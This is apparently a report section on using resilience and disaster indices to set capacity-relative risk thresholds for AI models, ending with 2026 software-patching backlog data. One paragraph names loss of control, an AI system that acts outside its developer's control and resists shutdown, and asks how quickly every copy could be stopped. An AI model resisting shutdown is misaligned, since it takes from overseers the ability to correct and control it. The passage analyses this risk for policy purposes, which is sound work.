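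The Global Health Security Index is the most relevant of these indices to biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security publish it to assess how prepared 195 countries are for epidemics and pandemics. The 2021 edition has 171 questions about each country, mostly about its published laws, plans and data. The answers produce scores in six categories: preventing the release of pathogens, detecting outbreaks, responding quickly, treating patients, following international norms, and the country's wider risk environment. The overall score, out of 100, is a weighted average of these six scores.

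This index is less relative than the others because countries score points for meeting stated standards. For example, a country gets full marks on one workforce measure if it has at least one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. The average overall score in 2021 was only 38.9, so a country could be well above average and still lack much of what the index measures. Australia ranked second in the world on dual-use research (research that could also help someone make a weapon) with a score of just 50%. It did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders.

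But meeting a standard doesn't give us R either. One epidemiologist per 200,000 people may be enough to trace a slow outbreak but far too few for a fast one. All four indices also turn their indicators into scores without units, so dividing 2,000 gas patients by a score of 5.7 would be meaningless.

### The Disaster Deficit Index

The engineer Omar Cardona and colleagues developed an index that keeps its units. Their Disaster Deficit Index compares a government's losses in a very severe disaster with the money it could raise to pay for them:

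**Disaster Deficit Index = loss from the maximum considered event / funds the government could obtain**

In *Disaster risk from a macroeconomic perspective*, Cardona, Ordaz and colleagues (2010) describe the maximum considered event as a disaster so severe that one at least as bad happens, on average, only once in a given number of years. They use periods of 50, 100 and 500 years. They estimate the loss by multiplying the value of the exposed property by the fraction that an event of that intensity would destroy, with adjustments for local conditions and uncertainty. They count only losses the government would have to cover, which they take to be damage to public buildings and the homes of the poorest people.

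The funds come from seven sources. The table gives the figures, in millions of US dollars, for a 500-year event in two countries in 2008, with the two kinds of borrowing combined.

| | Honduras | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss to the government** | **3,984** | **17,544** |
| Insurance payments | 45 | 125 |
| Disaster reserves | 0 | 0 |
| Aid and donations | 396 | 4,910 |
| New taxes | 0 | 0 |
| Money moved from other budgets | 131 | 30,937 |
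| Foreign and domestic borrowing | 0 | 6,078 |
| **Total funds** | **572** | **42,049** |
| **Disaster Deficit Index** | **6.96** | **0.42** |

A value above 1 means that the government could not pay for the damage even if it borrowed as much as it could. Honduras would be about $3.4 billion short. Mexico would lose more than four times as much but could cover it, mostly with money taken from other parts of its budget.

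This is a capacity-relative threshold with k equal to 1, and it gives the opposite result to an absolute one. Mexico's disaster would exceed an absolute limit of $10 billion, but Honduras's would not. Even California's limit of $1 billion would be too high for Honduras. If a cyberattack had cost the Honduran government $1 billion in 2008, the cost would have exceeded the highest estimate of its funds, while Mexico could have paid it many times over.

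The result depends heavily on what counts as capacity. Aid and donations provide 69% of the Honduran total. Without them, Honduras could raise only $176 million, and its index would rise from 6.96 to about 23. The UN's older definition of a disaster, which was based on whether a society could cope using its own resources, would support leaving aid out. Cardona and colleagues also assume that donors give more after a larger disaster. As a result, Honduras scores slightly worse in a 100-year event, at 7.00, than in a 500-year one. Quarantelli describes catastrophes that destroy capacity and cut off help from neighbours, which suggests that aid can also shrink as a disaster grows.

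The choice of event matters as well. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Indicators of Disaster Risk and Risk Management*, which applies the index to 17 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, calls its reference point "arbitrary". Five of the 17 countries are above 1 for a 50-year event, eight for a 100-year event and 12 for a 500-year event. (Cardona and colleagues write that 17 of 19 countries are above 1 for a 500-year event, but their own estimate of Chile's funds puts Chile at 0.37, so the Bank's count is probably right.)

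Nevertheless, stating the event has a major advantage because it adds a likelihood, which the harm limits in AI frameworks lack. A 50-year event has an 18% chance of happening within ten years, and a 500-year event has a 2% chance. A regulator could therefore set a complete risk threshold, such as no more than a 2% chance in ten years that losses exceed the available funds. Honduras was far over that limit in 2008, since even a 50-year event would have cost more than four times what the country could raise.

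The index counts money and not lives, so a country could score 0.4 for an earthquake that killed thousands of people. It also leaves out droughts and other slow disasters because their costs come later. Researchers still use it, and *A macroeconomic disaster risk analysis* (2022) applied it to Chile. But the index takes its loss estimates from models of earthquakes and hurricanes, which draw on long records of how often these occur. Developers have no such record for attacks that use AI, so they could borrow the index's denominator much more easily than its numerator.

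The same research programme also tried to account for small disasters that add up. Its Local Disaster Index covers only events with at most 50 deaths, and measures how many occur and how widely they are spread across a country's municipalities, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Index of Governance and Public Policy in Disaster Risk Management*. California's limit for a single AI incident begins almost exactly where this index stops. A similar index for AI could pick up the 30 hospital break-ins that no single-incident limit would catch.

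### An index for AI risks

Some indices already rate countries' readiness for AI, but they usually measure readiness to benefit from it. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. A country could score well on all of these and still have no antidote to a nerve agent. Good digital infrastructure may even give attackers more targets.

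Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to assess a country's readiness for harm before any shock occurs, when there is little or no record of past responses. They divide its indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and offer an initial set for two kinds of attack.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health; everyday hospital capacity; crowding and travel; extremist groups; access to weapons materials and expertise |
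| **Coping capacity** | Tracking of and response to incidents; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software patches | Emergency plans and services; specialists and trained medics; protective equipment; stocks of medicines |
| **Adaptive capacity** | Training of future staff; secure software design; security standards; public knowledge of AI and cyber safety | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; sharing of information on threats; long-term health planning; public preparedness |

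Three further indicators of vulnerability apply to both kinds of attack: economic development, the state's ability to govern, and democracy and peace. Adaptive capacity also includes defences that use AI, such as systems that detect outbreaks or find and fix software flaws on a large scale. The same advances that help attackers may therefore also increase R.

Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as only indicative, and some seem misplaced. The presence of extremist groups makes an attack more likely but doesn't make people more susceptible to the gas, so it belongs with the hazard. The number of past cyberattacks is also ambiguous, since a country may report more attacks because it detects them better.

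### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried out the framework on Australia, which they chose because they knew its AI policy and expected to find good public data. They found plenty of figures, but these often pointed in different directions:

- The Global Health Security Index ranked Australia fifth in the world for the capacity of its health system. But Australia had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD.
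- The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index. But only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024.
- Australia scored 100% for real-time surveillance and reporting of disease. But only two of six Queensland hospitals in one survey had held chemical or biological training in the past year.

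These contradictions may arise because countries often earn high scores for having a law, plan or agency, while the less favorable figures measure what people have done or built. If so, a developer that relied on existing indices would tend to overestimate R.

The trial also had to rely on weak proxies. It used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to represent the number of cybersecurity professionals, although most programmers have never handled a security breach. The evidence on Australia's plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents includes a B− grade apparently given by Anthropic's AI model Claude. The same 100% score for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping capacity and adaptive capacity, so an overall score would have counted it twice.

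In the end, Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score, mainly because they lacked a baseline. They had not defined adequate resilience and had no comparable data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which could show that Australia was ahead of most countries but not whether it was ready. At most, they could conclude that Australia might improve in four areas: medical stockpiles and supply chains, chemical and biological screening and training, cybersecurity in government, and the cyber workforce.

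Data from other countries would make the comparison easier but would not solve the problem. A city of a million people with Australia's ratio of hospital beds would have 2,500 beds. Its hospitals could treat about 75 seriously injured patients an hour, or 600 in eight hours, by the rule of thumb behind the Medical Severity Index. If an attack seriously injured 2,000 people, H / R would be 3.3. With the OECD's average ratio of beds, the city could treat about 1,100 patients, but H / R would still be 1.8, so the city would remain far from ready for that attack.

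A better baseline would therefore start from a particular attack and work out what a society would need to handle it. The framework already includes some of the right things to count, such as beds, specialists and stocks of medicine. The information is lost only when someone converts the counts into ranks or scores.

### Using the scores to set safeguards

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the framework to guide their risk thresholds, safeguards and release decisions. A model with some offensive cyber skills might be a lower priority in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks. Where resilience is low, the developer might run different tests before release, or make the model refuse suspicious requests more readily. But the paper has no formula for turning an assessment into a threshold, and Gandhi and colleagues call it a preliminary input to a broader assessment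 of risk.

The suggestion also raises the question of whose resilience counts. A developer can make its model stricter for users in a particular country, but an attacker in one country can use the model against hospitals in another. The victims' capacity to respond is what matters, and the developer usually doesn't know who the victims will be. National scores are probably more useful for deciding which threats to study, or where to send defensive tools, than for deciding how strictly to treat users in each country.

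A more serious gap is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control. The framework leaves it out, although it is one of the main risks in California's law and in several companies' policies. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it, but judged that the definitions needed to assess society's capacity were still too undeveloped. They point to early work on human oversight and emergency response that could fill the gap. It is also unclear what R would measure for a system that resists shutdown. It might be how quickly engineers could find and stop every copy, which depends much more on a few companies and data centres than on a country's income or hospitals.

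Gandhi and colleagues propose drawing the data from statistics, experts' judgements or questionnaires for local officials, and want affected communities to help decide which risks to include. Questionnaires could fill many of the gaps that the Australian trial revealed, but officials who want to avoid embarrassment may overstate their country's readiness, and they may understate it if a low score brings in money.

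## How well the indices predict actual harm

If an index measures capacity, countries with good scores should suffer less in a disaster than similar countries with bad ones. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test soon after the first Global Health Security Index came out in late 2019. The United States ranked first of 195 countries with a score of 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom ranked second with 77.9.

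### COVID-19 and the Global Health Security Index

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index with the early pandemic record of 36 OECD members. They ranked the countries on four measures up to 15 May 2020 and averaged the ranks: cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand, and the share of known cases that had recovered. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third in the world on the index, came last. New Zealand came first, although it was joint 35th on the index. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), so countries with better index scores tended to do worse.

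Parts of this comparison are unreliable. New Zealand's recovery rate appears as an impossible 124%, and the UK's as 0.45%, probably because hardly anyone was recording recoveries. Countries that test more people also find more cases. Abbey and colleagues did not adjust for age, although COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people. But the two top-ranked countries also had far higher recorded death rates than New Zealand. By mid-May the United States had recorded 260 deaths per million people and the UK 495, compared with four in New Zealand.

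A much larger and more careful study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues estimated how many people had caught the virus, including those official counts missed, and what share of them died. They then estimated what each country's figures would have been under average conditions. They adjusted infections for season, altitude, income and population density, among other things, and the death rate among infected people for factors such as income, body weight, smoking and, above all, age, which explained 47% of the variation in that rate between countries.

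The overall Global Health Security Index, its six categories, and the World Health Organization's evaluations of countries' preparedness had no meaningful association with either adjusted figure. Countries with more hospital beds or higher health spending didn't do better either. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, did have fewer infections, but infected people there were no less likely to die. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%.

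That is a big assumption, because countries with little trust between people also tend to have more corruption and inequality. Still, the result suggests that a society's capacity partly depends on whether people will follow advice, which a count of laboratories and laws leaves out. Willingness to follow advice matters most for slow, contagious threats. When gas victims need ventilators within three days, the number available probably matters more than whether people trust their neighbours.

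In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues did find the expected relationship. After they corrected countries' death rates for age and under-reporting, better-prepared countries had lower rates.

### Why the COVID-19 studies disagree

How well the indices predict harm depends partly on when researchers stopped counting deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the UK over time. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-rated countries tended to have lower death rates. The virus reached some countries months before others, and vaccines arrived only at the end of 2020. Death rates from May 2020 therefore partly reflect which countries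 the virus hit first.

Another problem is that well-prepared countries count more of their dead. Suppose countries A and B each lose 1,000 people per million, but A records 90% of the deaths and B records 30%. A will seem to have three times B's death rate. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the team's 2023 study, found that better-prepared countries did have more complete data. One member of the team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps publish the index, but the finding is plausible because official counts miss many deaths where few people get tested. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using excess mortality, which *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* defines as deaths from all causes minus the number expected from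 past trends.

Age and under-reporting can't explain the whole disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues corrected for both and still found no link with preparedness. The choice of outcome may explain some of it. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by the share of infected people who die, so if preparedness reduced each of these by 15%, deaths would fall by 28%. Bollyky and colleagues tested the two rates separately and set a very strict threshold for statistical significance because they were testing 28 factors, so they could have missed two small effects that combine into a larger one. They also adjusted first for national income, which may have removed some of the benefit of preparedness because rich countries tend to be better prepared.

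According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests concluded that the index had failed. It seems more likely that preparedness helped somewhat and that the early studies were poorly suited to detecting it. But this doesn't help a developer much in estimating R. Goldschmidt found a correlation of −0.55 between the score and deaths per person, so the score accounts for only about 30% of the variation between countries. The score was more closely related to the share of known cases that ended in death, with a correlation of −0.74, but that still leaves about 45% of the variation unexplained. These correlations also don't show how large an outbreak a particular country could handle.

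### Social vulnerability and disaster losses

Researchers can test the indices across thousands of floods and storms, rather than one pandemic, but few have done so. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, searched for articles from 2008 to 2017 on social vulnerability indices and hazards. Of the 116 they found, only 11 tested an index against what happened to people or property in a disaster, and only half of those accounted for the strength of the hazard.

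The broadest comparison is by Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*. They tested five American indices in ten south-eastern states, using more than 67,000 records of disasters in individual counties between 2000 and 2012. The disasters caused over $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths. Two of the indices are called the Social Vulnerability Index; one is Susan Cutter's and the other is from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other three measure resilience, so a high score should go with less harm.

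In their analysis of property losses, Bakkensen and colleagues adjusted for the strength of the event, the value of the property at risk and how often disasters struck the county. They made simpler adjustments in their analyses of deaths and disaster declarations. The table gives the results.

| Index | Property losses | Deaths | Federal disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities | Opposite of expected | No clear link | Opposite of expected |
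| Community Disaster Resilience Index | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Resilience Capacity Index | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Cutter's Social Vulnerability Index | As expected | No clear link | As expected |
| CDC's Social Vulnerability Index | As expected | As expected | Opposite of expected |

No index passed all three tests. The results for declarations matter least, since presidents decide on them partly for political reasons. The Baseline Resilience Index's failure on property losses is more worrying, because the index is well known and its makers chose the indicators carefully. In the counties that both cover, it has a correlation of 0.81 with the Community Disaster Resilience Index, yet only the Community index predicted losses in the right direction. This weakens the case index-makers often make for a new index, which is that it agrees with an established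 one.

Where the indices predicted harm, the effects were modest. A county that scored one standard deviation worse on Cutter's index, a fairly typical gap between counties, lost about 17% more property in an event of the same strength. That is enough to interest a planner deciding where to look first. But even with the strength of the event and the other adjustments included, the calculations explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in property losses.

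Rufat and colleagues studied a single disaster in more detail: Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in 2012. They used federal records of who applied for aid and what they had lost to calculate four outcomes for each small census area: the share of people who applied for aid, the share of renters who lost possessions, the share of homes damaged, and property losses relative to the typical house price. They adjusted for flood depth and for the tendency of neighbouring areas to have similar results.

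Cutter's index predicted aid applications and damaged homes but not the other two outcomes. An index weighted by experts predicted everything except property losses. The CDC's index did worst. Areas it rated as more vulnerable had fewer damaged homes, fewer affected renters and smaller relative losses. The most successful method sorted areas into five types, such as places with many elderly people, nursing homes and mobile homes, instead of giving them scores. The types differed in the expected way on all four outcomes. Rufat had devised this method, so an independent test would be useful.

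The CDC's team disputed the test in *On the Validity of Validation* (Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues, 2019). They pointed out that poor people may struggle with the paperwork for federal aid, so applications are a doubtful measure of who suffered. They also found that the data listed a flood depth of zero for 201 New York areas that had flooded. These are good objections to the study, but they aren't evidence that the index works. Flanagan and colleagues accept that it failed to identify the most vulnerable people in this case, and argue that one set of outcomes from one storm can't settle whether it is useful elsewhere.

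They disagree about Manhattan, where many people rent and don't own a car. Rufat and colleagues consider this a misleading sign of vulnerability, because Manhattan is rich, expensive and well served by trains. Flanagan and colleagues reply that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed how vulnerable people in crowded high-rise districts can be when they have few ways out. Both could be right. Not having a car is a poor predictor of flood damage to a tenth-floor flat, but it could matter a great deal if a gas attack closed the subway. A general vulnerability score can't distinguish between these cases, so a developer would need a separate assessment for each kind of attack.

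### How design choices change the ranking

An index can also fail before anyone checks it against a disaster. Seth Spielman and colleagues calculated Cutter's index 21 times from the same census data: once for the whole country, once for each of ten federal regions, and once for a state or group of states in each region. Smith and Holler (2023) explain and repeat the procedure in *Reproduction of Spielman et al.’s 2020 Evaluation of the Social Vulnerability Index*.

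A county's rank could change a lot when the calculation included different counties, even though its own people and houses stayed the same. Some indicators also changed direction, so that in certain versions higher unemployment made a county look less vulnerable. This happens because the method groups variables by how they rise and fall together, and those patterns differ between Texas and the country as a whole. Smith and Holler reproduced all 21 sets of scores exactly, so the instability comes from the method, not a coding mistake. A developer who used such an index could make a place look safer just by changing which other places it was compared with.

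The choice of weights causes similar trouble. Researchers can measure the problem with sensitivity analysis, recalculating an index many times with different reasonable choices and recording how much each choice changes the results. Rufat and colleagues report that a 2012 study by Eric Tate, one of Rufat's co-authors, used this method and found that rankings were highly sensitive to the weights in indices that group their indicators into themes before combining them.

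For example, of the two invented countries in the discussion of averages, C scored 9 for ambulances and 1 for hospitals, while D scored 4 for both. If ambulances get a weight of w and hospitals a weight of 1 − w, C's weighted average is 8w + 1 and D's is always 4, so C ranks first whenever w is above 0.375. An expert who weighted the two equally would rate C as better prepared, while one who gave ambulances a third of the weight would choose D. Neither weighting is unreasonable, and there is no way to decide between them from the data.

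INFORM's auditors found its scores much more stable than this. But stability is only a minimum requirement, since an index can produce the same wrong scores under every set of weights.

### What an index is good for

Jochen Hinkel, who studies adaptation to climate change, argued in 2011 that much of the dispute about vulnerability indicators comes from using them for unsuitable purposes. Hinkel considered six purposes, including raising awareness, allocating adaptation money and checking whether policies work, and concluded that indicators are suitable only for identifying vulnerable people and places. Even then, they work only at a local scale, where a few variables can describe the situation and researchers can learn from past harm. A national score for an AI-enabled attack that has never happened would not meet these conditions.

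Jon Barnett, Simon Lambert and Ian Fry criticised the Environmental Vulnerability Index, which combines dozens of environmental measures into one score per country. Their criticism applies to composite indices in general. Adding unlike things assumes that more of one makes up for less of another, as Country C's ambulances did for its lack of hospitals, and the total doesn't show which one is missing. Rufat's five types preserve the combinations that a single score averages away, so their success after Hurricane Sandy is some evidence for this criticism.

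Defenders reply that the indices were never meant to predict the outcome of a pandemic. Bollyky and colleagues, despite their negative results, agree that the makers of the Global Health Security Index and the WHO's evaluations wanted instead to find gaps in national capacity and direct money towards them. More than 60 countries have drawn up national plans after a WHO evaluation. Better laboratories might not have made much difference to COVID-19 but could still matter against another disease.

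Flanagan and colleagues make a similar case for the CDC's index. Its database includes the number of households without a vehicle in each area, so local planners can work out how many buses an evacuation needs. It also includes the number of people who need warnings in a language other than English. Flanagan and colleagues say the index is most useful for advising knowledgeable local officials before a disaster, and they expect those officials to add information the census leaves out.

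This is a fair defence of the information in an index, but a weaker defence of its score. The planner with the buses uses a count of households and could ignore the score. A government that uses its score to guide investment still needs some reason to think that raising the score will reduce harm. Bakkensen and colleagues add that even a validated index may not show officials which indicator to improve. They think indices may be most useful for screening, to find places or services that deserve a closer look.

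They also suggest grouping indicators by function, such as electricity, transport or housing, and by stage, such as absorbing the initial shock or recovering from it. Researchers could then test each group against an outcome it should predict. For example, they might check whether the recovery indicators predict how many days schools stay closed. For AI, an index of hospitals' ability to work without their computers would be much easier to test than a national score for resilience to cyberattacks.

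### What a threshold would need

A developer who made safeguards depend on an index would need more from it than a disaster planner does. Rufat and colleagues, writing about disaster planning, already advise caution about using social vulnerability indices for "high-stakes decision making". A capacity-relative threshold needs an absolute unit, so that someone can divide the load by the capacity. It also needs a known margin of error, protection against manipulation, and data recent enough to describe the society the model will affect.

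Of the indices described so far, only the Disaster Deficit Index meets the first requirement. The counts in the CDC's database would be more useful for setting a threshold than the CDC's ranking based on them.

None of the indices has a known margin of error for R. Recalculating an index with different weights shows how much its results depend on its makers' choices, and comparing it with past disasters can show whether its scores rise or fall with actual harm as expected. Neither test would support an estimate as specific as a country being able to treat 400 patients, give or take 50.

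Manipulation is hard to prevent without making the index less useful. The social vulnerability indices are fairly safe from it because a government can't easily change its population's age or income, but they contain little about emergency response. The Global Health Security Index contains much more, but it relies on public information, so a government could gain points by publishing a plan that nobody has rehearsed. Abbey and colleagues complain that the index's experts didn't directly consult the officials responsible for emergencies. Consulting them might reveal hidden weaknesses, but if access to a new AI model depended on their answers, the officials would have a reason to exaggerate how prepared they are.

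The indices can also be out of date. The CDC issued its index for 2000, 2010, 2014, 2016 and 2018, and the version of the Baseline Resilience Index that Bakkensen and colleagues tested used figures mostly from 2000. Old data may be acceptable for housing or age, which change gradually, but they are much less acceptable for cyber-defence, where a newly discovered flaw can make last month's assessment wrong. INFORM publishes more often, but a new edition may still use some old data.

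Error in the capacity estimate matters most because it shifts the point at which the rule takes effect. The capacity-relative rule triggers when the load reaches k times the estimated capacity. Suppose B can ventilate 400 patients but the developer estimates 500. If k is 1, an attack that left 450 people needing ventilators would not trigger the rule, even though 50 of them would go without one.

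The developer can guard against this by lowering k. If the estimate may exceed the true capacity by a fraction e, the safe value is:

**k = 1 / (1 + e)**

The table applies this formula to the original estimates of 3,000 ventilated patients for Country A and 400 for B.

| Estimate may be too high by | Safe value of k | Patients needed to trigger the rule in A | Patients needed to trigger the rule in B |
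|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3,000 | 400 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 2,400 | 320 |
| 67% | 0.6 | 1,800 | 240 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1,500 | 200 |

An error of 67% is realistic, because the hospital in Vienna overestimated its capacity by that much. It planned for five severely injured patients, but simulations suggested that it could treat only three. If the developer allowed for the same error in national figures, the attack that injured 2,000 people would trigger the rule in A as well as in B. The developer would then treat the two countries alike, as it would under an absolute limit of 1,000 casualties, but with the extra work of measuring their hospitals. Any allowance above 50% has this effect, and none of the tests so far suggests that an index could estimate R more accurately than that.

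## Response capacity measured directly: software patching in 2026

Indices estimate a country's capacity indirectly, from things like its laws and hospital beds. In software security, people can count how many flaws researchers report each week and how many the software's makers fix. Since spring 2026, Anthropic has published such counts for flaws that its AI models found in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. These counts come closer to a direct estimate of R than any of the indices do.

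### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Someone first has to find a possible flaw, then check whether it is real and how serious it is. They disclose it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Each user remains vulnerable to attacks through the flaw until they install the patch. The table follows Anthropic's findings through these steps, using its dashboard of reports (Anthropic, 2026).

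| Step | Who does the work | Total by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claude, Anthropic's AI model family | 37,966 possible flaws |
| Checking | Six outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, of which 6,009 were real |
| Disclosing | Anthropic and the security firms | 5,087, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked |
| Patching | The software's maintainers, often volunteers | 629 |
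| Installing | Everyone who runs the software | Not counted |

Suppose maintainers start with a backlog of B disclosed flaws, receive f more each week and patch p each week. Then:

**Backlog after t weeks = B + (f − p) × t**

When f exceeds p, the backlog of unpatched flaws grows, and more systems stay exposed to any attacker who finds the same flaws. The ratio f / p is a version of H / R in which both load and capacity are rates. If k is 1, a capacity-relative rule would trigger when flaws arrive as fast as maintainers can patch them.

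The load depends on the model's capability, as H(c, s) does. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, went unnoticed for 27 years until an Anthropic model found it. The flaw became much more dangerous once a machine could find it cheaply. Capacity also depends on the load, because maintainers have to read every report before they can fix anything. Many were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to write patches.

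### The backlog in May

Anthropic announced its programme for finding and fixing these flaws on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme gave a group of companies and software organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

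Its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives separate figures for flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had disclosed 530 of these flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 were confirmed and awaiting disclosure. The backlog was therefore 1,282 flaws, of which maintainers knew about 455.

More serious flaws probably remained to be disclosed. The model had rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that about 62% were serious. If the same share of the other 4,450 were serious, that would add roughly 2,800 flaws.

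Only 14% of the disclosed flaws had a patch. Security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called this "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release in detail. Anthropic's explanation was that it was early, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded.

The early date matters because maintainers need time to patch each flaw. Suppose Anthropic had reported ten flaws a day for the 45 days since the launch, and maintainers had patched each one exactly 30 days after hearing about it. By day 45 they would have received 450 reports and patched only 150, a third of the total, without anyone being late. The software industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, so many of the maintainers still had plenty of time.

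Anthropic also put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This presumably includes only finished patches, in which case it leaves out the slowest ones and makes maintainers look faster than they were. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, which makes them look slower because Anthropic then has to find the fixes by scanning the code.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time. In June, the security company VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public list, although Anthropic had reported 88 published advisories. Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends, because publishing them sooner would help attackers. Until then, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders confirm later that nobody has altered the finding. An auditor can therefore check the figures eventually, but not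 when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

### The backlog in November

The dashboard shows what happened once the maintainers had had more time. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, recorded the dashboard's totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. These totals cover flaws of every severity, so they are larger than the figures for serious flaws alone.

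| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Backlog | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% | |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers were receiving 6.6 reports for every flaw they were known to have patched. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws on 2 November, maintainers would have needed almost four years to clear the backlog at their known rate of patching.

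The early date can no longer explain most of this. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May, 61% of the flaws disclosed by then would still have no known patch more than five months later.

But the figure of 6.6 probably overstates the problem for serious flaws. Some of the unchecked reports will be false alarms, and others concern flaws too minor to be worth a volunteer's time. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked reports, and its model rated only 175 of those flaws as serious. Anthropic also probably still doesn't know about some patches. But f and p would be equal only if maintainers had made more than six times as many patches as Anthropic knows about, which seems unlikely.

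If a regulator used this backlog, the count would be harder to manipulate if it started with confirmed flaws rather than disclosed ones. Anthropic could shrink the published backlog by disclosing fewer flaws, as some maintainers had asked, but the flaws would still be in the software. The security firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic has passed on only 1,862 of them, although others had already reported some of the rest.

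### Why some organisations patch faster

Companies patched their own code much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks since its launch. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of companies or the severity of the flaws. Anthropic plausibly explains the gap by noting that a company can order its staff to fix its own code, while an open-source project usually relies on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

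Open-source projects can also patch flaws quickly if they have enough people. Mozilla, which employs developers to work on Firefox's public code, fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than 1,000 flaws in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

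A national average would hide these differences. A bank could fix every flaw in its own code within a month and still depend on a small open-source library whose only maintainer has a full-time job elsewhere. The slowest part of the system limits the bank's capacity, as with the ambulance crews and hospital beds.

AI can increase society's capacity to respond as well as the load on it. Companies made their 2,100 fixes with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. However, AI has so far helped most with finding flaws, and organisations with enough staff to act on the findings have benefited most.

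Faster patching also creates more work for whoever has to install the patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch, because the victim hasn't installed it in time. Installation may be the most important step for an ordinary hospital or water company, but Anthropic's dashboard can't count it.

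A growing backlog has not yet led to a matching increase in harm. When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Those attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The early damage therefore seems to come from organisations neglecting basic precautions, and an estimate of R based only on new patches would miss it.

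### Two reasons to hold a model back

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models in 2026 because of the models' cyber capabilities. The two main reasons they gave have different implications for when a company should release a model.

One reason to withhold the model is that the company's safeguards against misuse were too weak. If that is the problem, the company should release the model once its safeguards work, even if many flaws remain unpatched. The other reason is that defenders need time to patch the flaws, and only this one depends on society's capacity to respond. In that case, release should depend on how much of the backlog defenders have cleared. The company might have to wait even if its own safeguards were excellent, since other companies' models could find the same flaws.

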